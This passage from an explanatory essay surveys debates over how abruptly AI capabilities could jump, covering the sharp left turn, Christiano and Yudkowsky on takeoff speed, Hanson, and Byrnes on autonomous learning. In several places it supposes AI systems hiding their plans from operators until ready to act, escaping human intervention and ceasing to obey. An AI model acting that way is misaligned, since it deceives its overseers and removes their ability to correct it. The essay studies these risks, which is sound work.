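2. **Discovery by training.** Gradient descent, or something like it, must find those patterns and not settle for a large collection of separate tricks.
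3. **Abrupt arrival.** The patterns must come together over a short time. If they improve a little with each new model, ability will rise in many domains together, but gradually.
4. **Reach.** They must work in domains that give a system power over the world, such as engineering and biology, as well as in games and examinations.

Soares gives reasons for the first two in his discussion of the attractor well. He discusses abrupt arrival by reporting an objection, answering it with a comparison to human evolution and listing some replies, and then declines to argue further. He describes his introduction of the turn as "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it". The claim that the new domains will allow a system to reshape the world is part of the same summary, so he also asserts it without argument.

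Two months later, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, separated the parts of the claim. They were members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their version has three main claims:

- An AI system's capabilities will generalize far. It will do well in many domains that its training did not optimize for, without special tuning for each.
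- Alignment techniques that worked earlier will fail during this transition.
- People will be unable to intervene, because they either don't notice in time or notice and can't fix the problem fast enough.

The team added two optional claims that would make the situation more dangerous. The first is that capabilities in different domains will generalize at the same time, and the second is that they will do so in a discrete step rather than continuously. Only the second claim describes a discontinuity, and the team did not treat it as necessary for the danger. One of the researchers later observed that a broader "consensus" account of AI risk relies on far-reaching generalization and failed intervention, but on neither of the optional claims. The Alignment Forum's short definition of a sharp left turn doesn't mention speed either. A person could therefore accept much of Soares's warning and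 still expect a continuous takeoff.

### Shared structure and whether training finds it

The apple example shows how one method can cover many cases, but branches of science have less in common than piles of apples do. A reader of the DeepMind post questioned whether even humans generalize in the post's sense. People who learn to crawl on hardwood can also crawl on carpet, but people who learn to hunt fly larvae need more training to hunt big game.

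Bensinger separates the ability to learn a subject from knowledge of it. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he says that an AI with the mental machinery for every science might still be bad at physics, for the same reason that many clever people can't solve physics problems. So the hunter's need for more training is compatible with a shared method. But the method may not be enough for a sudden gain, because a system that has it may still need time and data to learn each subject.

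Bensinger also explains why some skills don't carry over to other fields. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, only has to consider sequences of Go positions. To reason about the physical world, a system must decide how much detail to use and which few of an enormous number of facts bear on its question. He thinks many of AlphaGo's ways of ignoring irrelevant possibilities may be specific to Go, whereas a scientist needs ways that work in any field. If he is right, training will produce shared patterns of thought only when its tasks require them.

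If the shared method were simple and useful everywhere, training should have found it in the small networks of the 1990s, and programmers would now use it for everything from sorting lists to recognizing images. A defender can answer that general reasoning helps only when it has a large body of knowledge to work on, and that a small network solving a simple problem does better with a narrow trick. This reply is plausible, and it would mean that the method appears only in networks that are large enough and have learned enough.

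Soares expects developers to get there if they push their systems far enough, and points out that natural selection did so without trying. Krakovna and colleagues suggest several ways in which it might happen:

- Training might replace a network's many specialized rules with one general procedure for learning, which would let it pick up new subjects much faster.
- A system might gain a memory that keeps growing until its accumulated knowledge reaches a critical point.
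- It might learn a quicker way of thinking, so that the computing power which used to give it a day's worth of thought now gives it a week's.
- It might write notes for itself or search for better prompts, and so learn faster than gradient descent can teach it.

The term "generalization" covers quite different processes in this list. In the example of the general learning procedure, gradient descent finds everything that matters. In the example of the notes, training gives the system a start and the system then makes much of the progress itself, which is closer to the snowballing in Soares's follow-up post.

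### Whether the arrival would be abrupt

Shared structure explains why abilities in many domains would rise together, but it gives little indication of how fast they would rise. If each new model learns the general method slightly better than the last, people will see broad, steady progress with no break in the trend.

Soares uses evolution to answer people who say that before a small team could build such an AI, a larger organization such as a government would have a somewhat weaker version, which would keep any one system from taking control of the future. He argues that natural selection worked continuously and still produced a species that sharply broke existing trends in measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity. He acknowledges several possible replies, including that the decisive change was culture and that nothing inside our own culture could repeat it. *Does human evolution imply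 a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the break to a bottleneck specific to evolution, which vanished once humans could pass substantial knowledge from one generation to the next. AI developers may have left no such bottleneck in place.

Another argument for a threshold is the comparison in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* between general intelligence and Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A programming language lacks this ability if all its loops must stop after a preset number of rounds. Adding loops with no preset limit is a small change, but it gives the language this ability.

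This shows that sharp thresholds of generality can exist, but it is weaker evidence about takeoff. Takeoff depends on what a system can do with limited time and memory, and a universal language may run too slowly to be useful for a given task. A designer also adds the loop in a single step, while gradient descent changes billions of weights by small amounts.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a mechanism they call a capability overhang. A system improves at many skills, but weakness in one of them holds back its performance in most domains. When something removes that weakness, the system can use all the ability it has built up. This mechanism doesn't require a threshold in general ability itself.

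Suppose an AI's score in each field is the lower of two scores, its knowledge of the field and its skill at planning. Its planning score starts at 10.

| Field | Knowledge | Score when planning is 10 | Score when planning is 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 80 | 10 | 75 |
| Biology | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| Psychology | 60 | 10 | 60 |

Raising planning from 10 to 75 multiplies the score by six or more in all three fields, with no new learning in any of them. But the speed of the gain depends on how fast planning improves. The scores jump overnight if planning does, but if it rises by 5 points a month, psychology reaches its limit after ten months, biology after twelve, and physics reaches 75 after thirteen.

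The team therefore looks for what could quickly remove the weakness. A system might learn how its own training and deployment work and use that knowledge in its plans. It might also find a better way to learn from low-quality data. The team compares this to few-shot prompting, in which a model given a few worked examples in its input performs a task it had seemed unable to do. The model already had the ability, since prompting doesn't change its weights.

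An overhang is thus a way for training to produce a jump without self-modification. The size of the jump depends on how long the weakness lasts while the other skills grow. If people can easily fix the weakness, someone will probably try this on an earlier and weaker model, and the jump will be smaller. A large jump can happen only if everyone misses the fix for a long time or the fix works only on models above a certain level.

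In his 2023 essay, Bensinger gives a further reason to expect a fast jump. Even narrow AI, he says, often quickly passes the human range. He cites Go, where programs went within a year from losing to the weakest professionals to being unbeatable by the strongest. He thinks general scientific AI would do the same because the human brain is nowhere near the limit of what is possible. People can hardly multiply two small multi-digit numbers in their heads, while a machine could keep track of thousands of mathematical structures at once. An AI could pull ahead of people in many ways, including speed, mathematical ability and extra hardware, and any one of them might be enough.

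This is a good argument against a long pause at the human level, but it does not show that AI would reach that level suddenly. A system that improves steadily would also pass through the human range without stopping. Bensinger notes that Christiano's gradual scenarios, as he understands them, also leave little time between human-level scientific ability and superintelligence. The two sides disagree about how much warning would come before that short period.

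### Whether it reaches the sciences

Bensinger makes the fullest case for reach. In the comments on *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, he argued that humans never evolved separate mental equipment for each science. The same brain handles astrophysics, biotechnology, economics and topology, though none of these fields existed where it evolved. He concluded that developers can build AI so that a system able to do one science has the machinery to do the rest. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, calls a system with this machinery "STEM-level AGI" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics).

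He also argued that the effects would come in a burst. Starting a new field creates knowledge where there was none, one discovery often leads to several others, and sometimes many facts suddenly make sense together. By his account, the human sciences all appeared within a few decades or centuries, so an AI with the same machinery could open up many fields at about the same time. Together, those fields might change the world even if no single one did.

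The historical part of this argument is weaker than the part about shared machinery. Human brains had roughly their present form for many thousands of years before there was any astrophysics or biochemistry, and people first had to develop writing, mathematics and instruments. The sudden growth of science is therefore better evidence that accumulated knowledge can reach a tipping point than that general ability produces results as soon as it appears. An AI that learns from human writing would start with much of that knowledge, so its delay could be far shorter, but it would still need experiments to answer open questions.

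Bensinger's claim is easier to check than Soares's. He thinks a narrow system could in principle match clever people across all the work of one hard science, or perform open-heart surgery with a high success rate in an ordinary, messy operating theatre, without the machinery for the other sciences. In practice, he very strongly expects developers to build general reasoners that can do these things before they work out how to build narrow systems that can. If a narrow system does either one first, that will be evidence against his claim.

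## The view that neither causes a jump

Paul Christiano and Robin Hanson accept much of what both accounts assume, but they doubt that either generalization or self-modification will cause a sudden jump. They expect AI to eventually take over the work of improving AI, and Christiano thinks developers will make their systems general as soon as they can. Christiano argued for this view in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it in a written chat, which began with Yudkowsky responding to the essay heading by heading and then moved to a live exchange.

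### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano thinks that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. He then argues from competition. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half the money would probably have paid for an AI that could transform the economy, and its owners would have had six months of enormous profits. Christiano concludes that somebody would have taken the earlier opportunity, so weaker systems would already have changed the world by the time the company could train its AI.

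An Astral Codex Ten essay treats gradual progress as common sense, because people who can build something impressive now could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. It also cites the history of British economic output, where the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential curve. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a national total adds up thousands of technologies and would hide a jump in any one of them.

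A takeoff of this kind could still be very fast. Christiano expects it to last only a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The essay describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

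Yudkowsky disputes Christiano's inference that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much impact. An earlier system might contain 19 of the 20 ideas behind the final one and have hardly any of its effect. AlphaGo used mostly existing techniques, yet it broke the trend in Go. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had a cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Outside conditions can also create thresholds. An AI has a reason to wait while it can hide only 95 percent of its plans from its operators, and can act once it can hide them all. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes years. Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

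Christiano answered that his claim is about what the earlier system can do, regardless of how much of the technology it contains. If the final system could go FOOM in a day, then years earlier some other system could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. He thinks AlphaGo gained so much because Go programming had just moved from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that even this jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He expects the companies building the most powerful AI to have invested trillions of dollars between them, which would leave few cheap, large gains to find. A single trick might rescue a struggling project, but the leading projects would already be using it.

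This argument applies equally to a system that improves itself and to one that training has made general. It depends on steady competition, as Christiano's concessions show. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. Competition also doesn't always close gaps quickly. In the same chat, Christiano predicted that rivals would erode Nvidia's large profit margin on AI chips, though he had just lost a similar bet over the previous year.

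### The candidate causes of a jump

In the essay, Christiano goes through the reasons people had given for expecting a jump. The last column of this table shows which account each would support.

| Candidate cause | Christiano's answer | Account it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Humans far outdid chimpanzees after a small change in the brain | Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness | Generalization |
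| General AI appears as a by-product of other work | People will see it coming and invest heavily | Both |
| One missing ingredient (a "secret sauce") makes everything work | This has been uncommon in the history of technology | Both |
| AI crosses a threshold of universality, beyond which it can learn anything | Designers will cross it as early as possible, with weak systems | Generalization |
| Understanding "clicks" all at once | He doesn't yet understand the argument | Generalization |
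| Powerful AI spreads much faster than present AI | AI of intermediate power will spread at an intermediate speed | Both |
| AI improves itself | AI that is mediocre at this will come before AI that is great at it | Self-modification |
| AI has little effect during training and a huge one on release | Someone else can train a slightly worse AI earlier | Both |
| Full automation removes the last human from a process | By then, people will be adding only a little to the output | Self-modification, if the process is AI research |

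Yudkowsky puts most weight on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Christiano answers that evolution gradually changes the traits it selects for, while other traits can change abruptly. He argues that chimpanzees are no use for building power stations because they were never selected for it, whereas people will design AI to be useful from the start. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this answer into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along, and the second is that AI developers will keep selecting for whatever makes their systems more capable.

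One reader pointed out to Christiano that von Neumann was far better at inventing technology than an average person, though their brains were about the same size. Christiano granted that his answer is somewhat weaker for this comparison, since evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky replied that the comparison shows what designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Only a modest number of genetic changes separates humans from chimpanzees, yet those changes made an enormous range of skills possible. So a small addition to some designs produces very general ability, and AI developers could come across such a design.

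This shows that such designs exist, but it is weaker evidence of what developers will have before they find one. Developers train language models on human writing, which teaches them useful skills long before they match people in general ability. Yudkowsky conceded that gradient descent leads somewhat more in that direction than evolution did, at least for large language models, but he didn't think this meant we should expect a gradual path.

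Christiano expects designers to give up speed or economy to achieve universality, so the first universal systems would be weaker than people. Yudkowsky found this very plausible, but thought it did not settle how fast progress would be afterward, because developers might immediately give the system a hundred times more computing power. The system might also start with access to its own program and with skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code or calculating exactly.

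The essay is thinnest on the idea that understanding clicks, which Christiano says only that he is unsure about. This idea is the closest of the candidates to the account Soares published four years later. Yudkowsky explained it as a common core of ability that evolution developed for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals and that also turned out to work for building spaceships. He thought many skills had seemed to click together between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano's main argument against the idea is his general one that a slightly worse version comes first.

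Christiano asked for historical examples of a missing ingredient, and Yudkowsky offered several, including fission weapons, the Wright brothers' work on stability, and the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Another reader suggested looking for algorithms that changed how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Christiano knew of none with much economic impact, but said he would probably change his view a lot if such cases were common.

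### Why k above 1 is no special threshold

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's answer on self-improvement that, even in a simple model, a multiplication factor of 0.999 is hugely different from one of 1.001, because a chain dies out below 1 and grows above it. A mediocre self-improver might therefore come only a month, or even an hour, before a great one. He compared this with the 10,000 years in which humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms.

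Christiano returned to the subject in a June 2022 comment on Soares's post about recursive self-improvement. He argued that the model of k is too simple, because people can build even very weak systems with k above 1. For example, a coding tool might help its makers find 1.1 times as many improvements in each yearly release as in the one before. Its k would be 1.1, but nobody would call that an explosion. Christiano wrote that the important question is how long a system takes to make a given kind of improvement.

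If each round takes a time τ, the number of improvements per round doubles in

T = τ × ln 2 / ln k.

At k = 1.1, ln 2 / ln k is 0.693 / 0.0953, or about 7.3 rounds. That is about a week if each round takes a day, and about seven years if each takes a year.

| k | Rounds per doubling | Doubling time with one-day rounds | Doubling time with one-year rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 693 | 1.9 years | 693 years |
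| 1.1 | 7.3 | 1 week | 7.3 years |
| 2 | 1 | 1 day | 1 year |

If each round took a year, crossing the threshold at k = 1 would be easy to miss. After five rounds, one initial improvement would have grown to a total of about 4.7 at k = 0.9 and 7.7 at k = 1.1. Yudkowsky took time into account. In his example of the Chicago pile, delayed neutrons kept the growth slow enough to control, and he reserved the term "intelligence explosion" for cases with quick reinvestment.

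The two therefore disagree about whether the rounds shorten gradually. Christiano expects that at some point AI will make people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. The pace might double again six months later, and again three months after that. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it works about as fast as they do, so takeoff should begin at roughly the pace people have already reached.

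If human researchers contribute one unit of progress a year and AI contributes an eighth of a unit in the first year, doubling every year, total progress in successive years is about 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 units. AI catches up with people in the fourth year, and progress speeds up noticeably around then, but each year's total is predictable from the earlier ones. Christiano asked why AI should overtake people only when it can double its ability in ten seconds, instead of when doubling takes a year. He compared this to expecting culture to overtake biological evolution only once culture had become infinitely fast.

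Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution, and what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task needs, or how much results improve with fixed resources. Those measures would make his forecast testable. But the curve in the example is smooth because the example assumes that AI's contribution doubles steadily. If one discovery multiplied that contribution a hundredfold overnight, the total would jump too, so the argument still relies on a slightly worse version coming first.

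The length of a research round also depends on its slowest step. Suppose a round takes 100 days. If AI does 90 days' worth of the work almost instantly, the round takes ten days, and if it does 99, the round takes one. Automating the last day's work then brings the biggest speed-up. Christiano answers that people will be improving the output only modestly by then. If a human check adds 2 percent to quality and holds up everything else, a laboratory will drop it early. This answer works for steps that AI can do passably, but not for a step that AI cannot do at all until it gains some new ability.

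Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the bottlenecks are structural, so developing models faster doesn't by itself remove them. It predicts that researchers will at first work alongside increasingly capable AI agents on problems that neither could solve alone.

### Whether AI will be unusually good at AI research

In Yudkowsky's older account, the jump comes when AI can do AI theory. In his 2022 comment, Christiano asked why AI should reach that point long before it is good at other work. Improving AI is one of many things people do, and he expects AI to surpass people at it at roughly the same time as at the others. His rough guess, which he called made up, was that AI would surpass people at 15 to 60 percent of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research.

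He also thought the idea of a "codic cortex", a special sense for code, was a poor fit for the modern world. Models learn to write code using much the same styles and tools as human programmers. They would improve AI through ordinary research, trying many things in small steps, and competitors could adopt the results as they now adopt new training methods. He expected a clever innovation to cut the computing power needed for an impressive result by a factor of two, or perhaps ten, but not a hundred.

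If Christiano is right, the warning will be obvious. He expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other work, with a median guess of about $1 trillion. He thought it quite possible that the economy would double in one year without first having doubled over four years. But he gave a very low probability to a takeoff that lasted only weeks or came from a small team.

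One weakness of this view is that AI's income outside AI research may lag behind its ability. Yudkowsky stressed that regulators and cautious institutions slow the use of AI across most of the economy. A laboratory doesn't need their approval to use AI in its own research, so AI could transform that research first. AI companies have since begun to measure how much of their research AI does.

Christiano also expected a small speed-up in the design of new networks to come before a radical one. A reader doubted this, because the overall error of language models falls smoothly while particular skills can appear abruptly. The first model able to combine ideas from two fields might therefore produce five useful ideas at once instead of half an idea. Christiano's original comment partly addresses this, since he expected AI to automate some parts of a project while people still contributed to others.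 That would smooth out the effect of any single new skill.

These points about k and AI research count only against self-modification as the cause of a jump. Soares could accept them all. He replied that his view didn't rest mainly on self-improvement, though he said that he or Yudkowsky had perhaps confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds in the past.

### Hanson's many parts

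In a long series of blog posts in 2008, later collected in a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one project could pull far ahead. Hanson thinks AI's abilities will come from many separately developed parts. He argues that adapting AI to any one field takes a lot of components and knowledge, which people across the economy develop and sell or pass on to others. On this view, no single project can get very far ahead, because the others can get most of what it has, and no single discovery can bring a sudden gain. If a hundred parts contribute equally to a system's ability and a firm doubles the quality of one, the whole improves by 1 percent.

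He attributes humans' lead over chimpanzees to a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate culture. An AI that gained this ability would join a society that already has it, so it could not make a comparable leap.

Hanson accepts that AI will eventually improve itself. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he expected software copies of human brains to come first. He speculated that within a few years of those copies, less humanlike AI might be able to double its own productivity in weeks. He disputes the order of events and the idea that one project would take the gains.

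If he is right that each field needs its own parts, skills will not carry over between fields as Soares expects, and a self-improving AI will need parts that others make. But his hundred-part calculation holds only if the parts' contributions simply add up. If one weak skill holds back the others, as planning held back physics, biology and psychology in the capability overhang example, improving it can improve them all at once.

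Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. It discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Its design was simpler than its predecessor's, and its components had not come from a market. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against such rapid progress in Go.

Go is a closed game, though, in which a program can play itself millions of times and always learn who won. Language models are a better test, and they provide some evidence for each side. One model can write code, translate and answer medical questions, which fits badly with the idea of separate parts for each field. But these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and several companies sell models of similar ability, so no single project has pulled far ahead.

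Christiano disagrees with many of Hanson's detailed claims and thinks they distract from the strongest part of the case, the pressure to make AI useful.

### What would count against it

In 2021, Christiano pressed Yudkowsky to say what he expected to happen before the jump, since a view that makes no predictions gains no support when events surprise other people. They tried to agree on a bet about Codex, OpenAI's new system for writing code. Christiano predicted that its value would start small and rise smoothly. Yudkowsky felt he had no right to be surprised if it stagnated for five years or improved sharply in two. They found little to bet on, partly because Yudkowsky's model is consistent with ordinary progress right up to the jump.

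A reader of the 2022 discussion described how a jump could happen despite fierce competition. Companies might compete to build a shallow kind of intelligence that sells well, while general intelligence turned out to be a deeper kind with little commercial value until it was nearly complete. Nobody would then have built the slightly worse versions, and the first group to get it working could leap ahead, as DeepMind did in Go. This would undermine the basis of Christiano's argument, because the trends he wants to extend would be trends in the wrong kind of intelligence.

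## The view that learning directed by the system itself causes the jump

In 2022, Soares told Christiano that his view didn't rest mainly on self-improvement and pointed to human history instead. Natural selection pushed humans past certain thresholds, he wrote, and then a process that was "neither natural selection nor RSI" (recursive self-improvement) drove many further gains. He didn't name the process, but people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons while their brains hardly changed. He expects similar shocks from AI.

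Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, calls learning directed by the system itself "autonomous learning" in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). For him, the sharp left turn is the move from AI that can't learn in an open-ended way by itself to AI that can.

### Learning without a teacher

Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new information. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved for as long as it ran. But it had a built-in simulator that recognized checkmate and so scored every game correctly. Developers can do something similar for mathematics with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The people who built modern mathematics had no such checker. They relied on what Byrnes calls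 discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together, which improves with practice.

He divides progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them, so that new ideas build on old successes. Scientists do all three when they propose theories, discard the ones that fail and teach the rest to their students. An AI that only generates ideas is useful if a person does the selecting, but without that help it can produce a lot of nonsense. An AI that does all three could go as far beyond present knowledge as we have gone beyond the knowledge of ancient Egypt.

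Selection can rely on new evidence, discernment or both. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), accepts that AI might take off quickly if it sought out its own training data, for example by running very fast cycles of biological experiments. Byrnes objects to treating such data as the main limit. He compares evidence to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because it takes discernment to judge which measurements are worth making and what they mean. Some scientists make far more progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and the data needed to answer a question may already be published but badly analysed.

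He also considers a cynic's reply that people have made little progress in the fields that lack ready tests, such as moral philosophy and macroeconomics. He thinks the reply has some truth but is far too strong. Even that limited truth matters for takeoff. If discernment is weak where nothing checks it, a self-taught AI would improve quickly in mathematics and programming and more slowly elsewhere, so its abilities wouldn't all jump together.

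### Replacing evolution with a designer

Pope's main objection is that the human jump came from evolution's bottleneck in passing on knowledge, which AI training doesn't share. Each brain learned through billions of steps and died before natural selection took one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) quotes him as saying that a developer who wanted to repeat the human case would have to create an inner learner whose objective ignored human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

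Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI development, and had already argued this in 2021 in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. It distinguishes an outer algorithm from the inner algorithm it edits. In a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the learning procedure is the outer algorithm and the trained player is the inner one. In his revised analogy, the human genome corresponds to the code that developers write, and a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to the training run. Evolution corresponds at most to an automatic search for a few good settings.

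He therefore replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev. A hundred thousand years ago, Ev designs humans to pass on their genes. She gives them a learning algorithm and some innate drives, such as hunger, an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests them in Africa, where the drives work well. When she comes back in 2025, she finds people who use birth control, explore imaginary landscapes in video games and take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Nobody has altered her design, but people kept learning until they had created circumstances in which she never tested them, which Byrnes calls a self-generated distribution shift.

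The story is a partial answer to Pope. The bottleneck he describes vanished long ago, yet Byrnes is confident that Ev would be even more shocked after another 100,000 years, because the process is still running. But the story is much weaker evidence of how suddenly autonomous learning starts than of how far it can go. Byrnes would bet on a transition "more gradual than literally a single run", perhaps lasting a couple of years, and he expects people to waste the warning.

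One reader of the review thought that progress would stay smooth because scaling takes so much computing power. The reader cited Ord's estimate that the compute needed for training rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so doubling the accuracy takes about a million times as much compute (2^20). Byrnes replied that autonomous learning is separate both from scaling and from AI that does AI research. In his analogy, an AI that builds a better AI is like early humans breeding cleverer children, and humans advanced without doing that.

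### How much supervision the system has

Byrnes uses the same idea to explain why researchers disagree about alignment. Soares and Yudkowsky think capabilities generalize further than alignment, because the world exposes false beliefs and failed plans but doesn't correct bad goals in the same way. Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge argue that alignment generalizes further, because people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it, so an AI that has learned their preferences can apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he doesn't want one made.

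He traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about autonomy. If people work alongside the AI and understand each discovery, they can give feedback on the new options it creates. If the AI goes through many rounds of learning alone, it will meet options that nobody considered during its training, and it may stop obeying. He leans towards pessimism. People supply the selection and accumulation today, but he expects developers to build AI that doesn't need people for this. He also thinks the tenfold gains that some people hope AI will bring to alignment research would require this more dangerous kind of system.

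Supervision also affects the speed of takeoff. If a person has to understand every discovery before the AI builds on it, progress is limited by how fast that person can work. A sudden jump through autonomous learning is therefore most likely if developers let the system continue before they understand its discoveries.

### A different learning algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that large language models will never become such a system, whatever programs or extra training developers add. He expects researchers to get there by discovering a new kind of learning algorithm, which he calls the "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human brain, whose whole design has to fit in a small genome. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, which he believes all run more or less the same learning algorithm. Yet people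 use this one design for everything from farming to rocketry, much as Bensinger argued of the sciences.

He attaches numbers to the forecast, which he presents as guesses:

- Training a system to human level from scratch would take roughly one consumer graphics card, and a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so this would be about 2 × 10^22.
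- Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027* supposes millions.
- That stage would last between zero and two years, and a single training run might cover all of it.
- The new algorithm would probably arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025.

The second guess depends on a contrast with language models, which gain most of their ability by imitating human text. Imitation teaches useful skills quickly, but Byrnes expects it to level off near existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so most of the difficulty would be in making it useful at all. Once it could reach human level on its own, it could keep improving with little extra research, as AlphaZero did.

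The post puts this in terms of a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose both start at 1. If AI researchers raise optimization power to 100 while recalcitrance rises to 10, progress becomes ten times as fast. Progress also becomes ten times as fast if optimization power stays at 1 and a new algorithm cuts recalcitrance to 0.1. Forecasters who expect language models to cause a rapid takeoff usually have the rise in optimization power in mind, while Byrnes expects a new algorithm to cut recalcitrance.

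The jump he describes therefore doesn't need recursive self-improvement. He grants that the new systems could do excellent AI research, but thinks this would only shorten the last part of an already short period. He criticizes Yudkowsky for stressing AI's skill at AI research, because he expects that skill to come from a competence that works in every other field too.

Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version comes first also applies here. Byrnes concedes that sudden, very profitable breakthroughs are rare, though he mentions Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He asks what obstacle could keep impressive early versions from becoming superhuman after hundreds of person-years of work. A commenter suggests inefficiency, since early versions might need a thousand times as much computing power as the brain. Developers would then first run them on enormous clusters, perhaps combined with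 language models. Such a system could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter also estimates that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to get from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best humans.

In July 2026 Byrnes added a note that the long series of efficiency gains in language models comes from their dependence on data and computing power, and so wouldn't recur with a brain-like system. Byrnes may be right about the kind of gains, but the commenter's point still holds. The brain shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but not that the first working version will be nearly as efficient.

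### Learning or self-modification?

A system that never stops learning is constantly modifying itself under the broad definition of self-modification, as is a child learning to read. But the system's learning algorithm, which corresponds to the child's genome, stays as its designers wrote it. Yudkowsky distinguished learning from changes to the learning algorithm when critics said that humanity already improves itself.

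Autonomous learning therefore fits both accounts in part. It resembles Soares's attractor well because one general method works in many fields, and it resembles Yudkowsky's loop because the gains come from what the system does to itself. If practice improves the system's discernment, the system also gets better at recognizing the next improvement, and so meets the broad definition of recursive self-improvement without changing its code.

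Readers of Soares's posts raised three cases that fall near the border.

| Case | What changes | What makes the change | What the system contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model chooses its own fine-tuning data | Its weights | Gradient descent | The material |
| A reinforcement learner's actions affect what it meets next | Its weights | Gradient descent | The experience, perhaps unintentionally |
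| A model saves strategies in a database | The database | The model | The strategies and the decision to reuse them |

The reader who proposed the fine-tuning case expected it to be the most common form of self-modification, but thought that most gains would still come from more computing power. SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in June 2025, is an early example in which a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs* describes hypothetical systems that would go further by running scientific experiments to fill specific gaps in their abilities.

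In the second case, the system needn't intend to change. An agent that always avoids a dark room in a game never gets any practice there, so its habits affect which habits training strengthens. In the third case, the network doesn't change, but the system can still behave differently the next day. The reader who raised this case said the change happens in the model's "extended cognition", outside the model.

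In all these cases the learning algorithm stays the same. When a model edits weights directly, it comes closer to self-modification in the older sense. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* (2026) likens ordinary training to natural selection and direct edits to genetic engineering.

### What current models lack

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available models could not yet generate, select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. He accepted that they had discernment, since they often notice that an idea makes no sense, but argued that their corrections don't last. A person who spots a mistake can drop the belief for good, while a released model usually keeps the same weights and loses the correction when the conversation ends. Notes preserve some of it, but he considers text in a model's context far more limited than a change to its weights.

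Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Old and new skills depend on the same weights, and gradient descent changes those weights to reduce the error on a new task without accounting for the damage to old ones. A common remedy is to mix old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training data. *CLaaS* (2026) does this by storing a model's experiences during use and training on them repeatedly. It also cites a 2025 finding that larger language models forget more. If that holds for the largest models, scaling alone won't solve the problem.

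Researchers were still working on continual learning later in 2026. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* appeared in July, and *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* appeared in October. Companies already sell a supervised form of continual learning. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory retrains customers' models on feedback from their daily work. Its founders distinguish this from recursive self-improvement because people stay in control.

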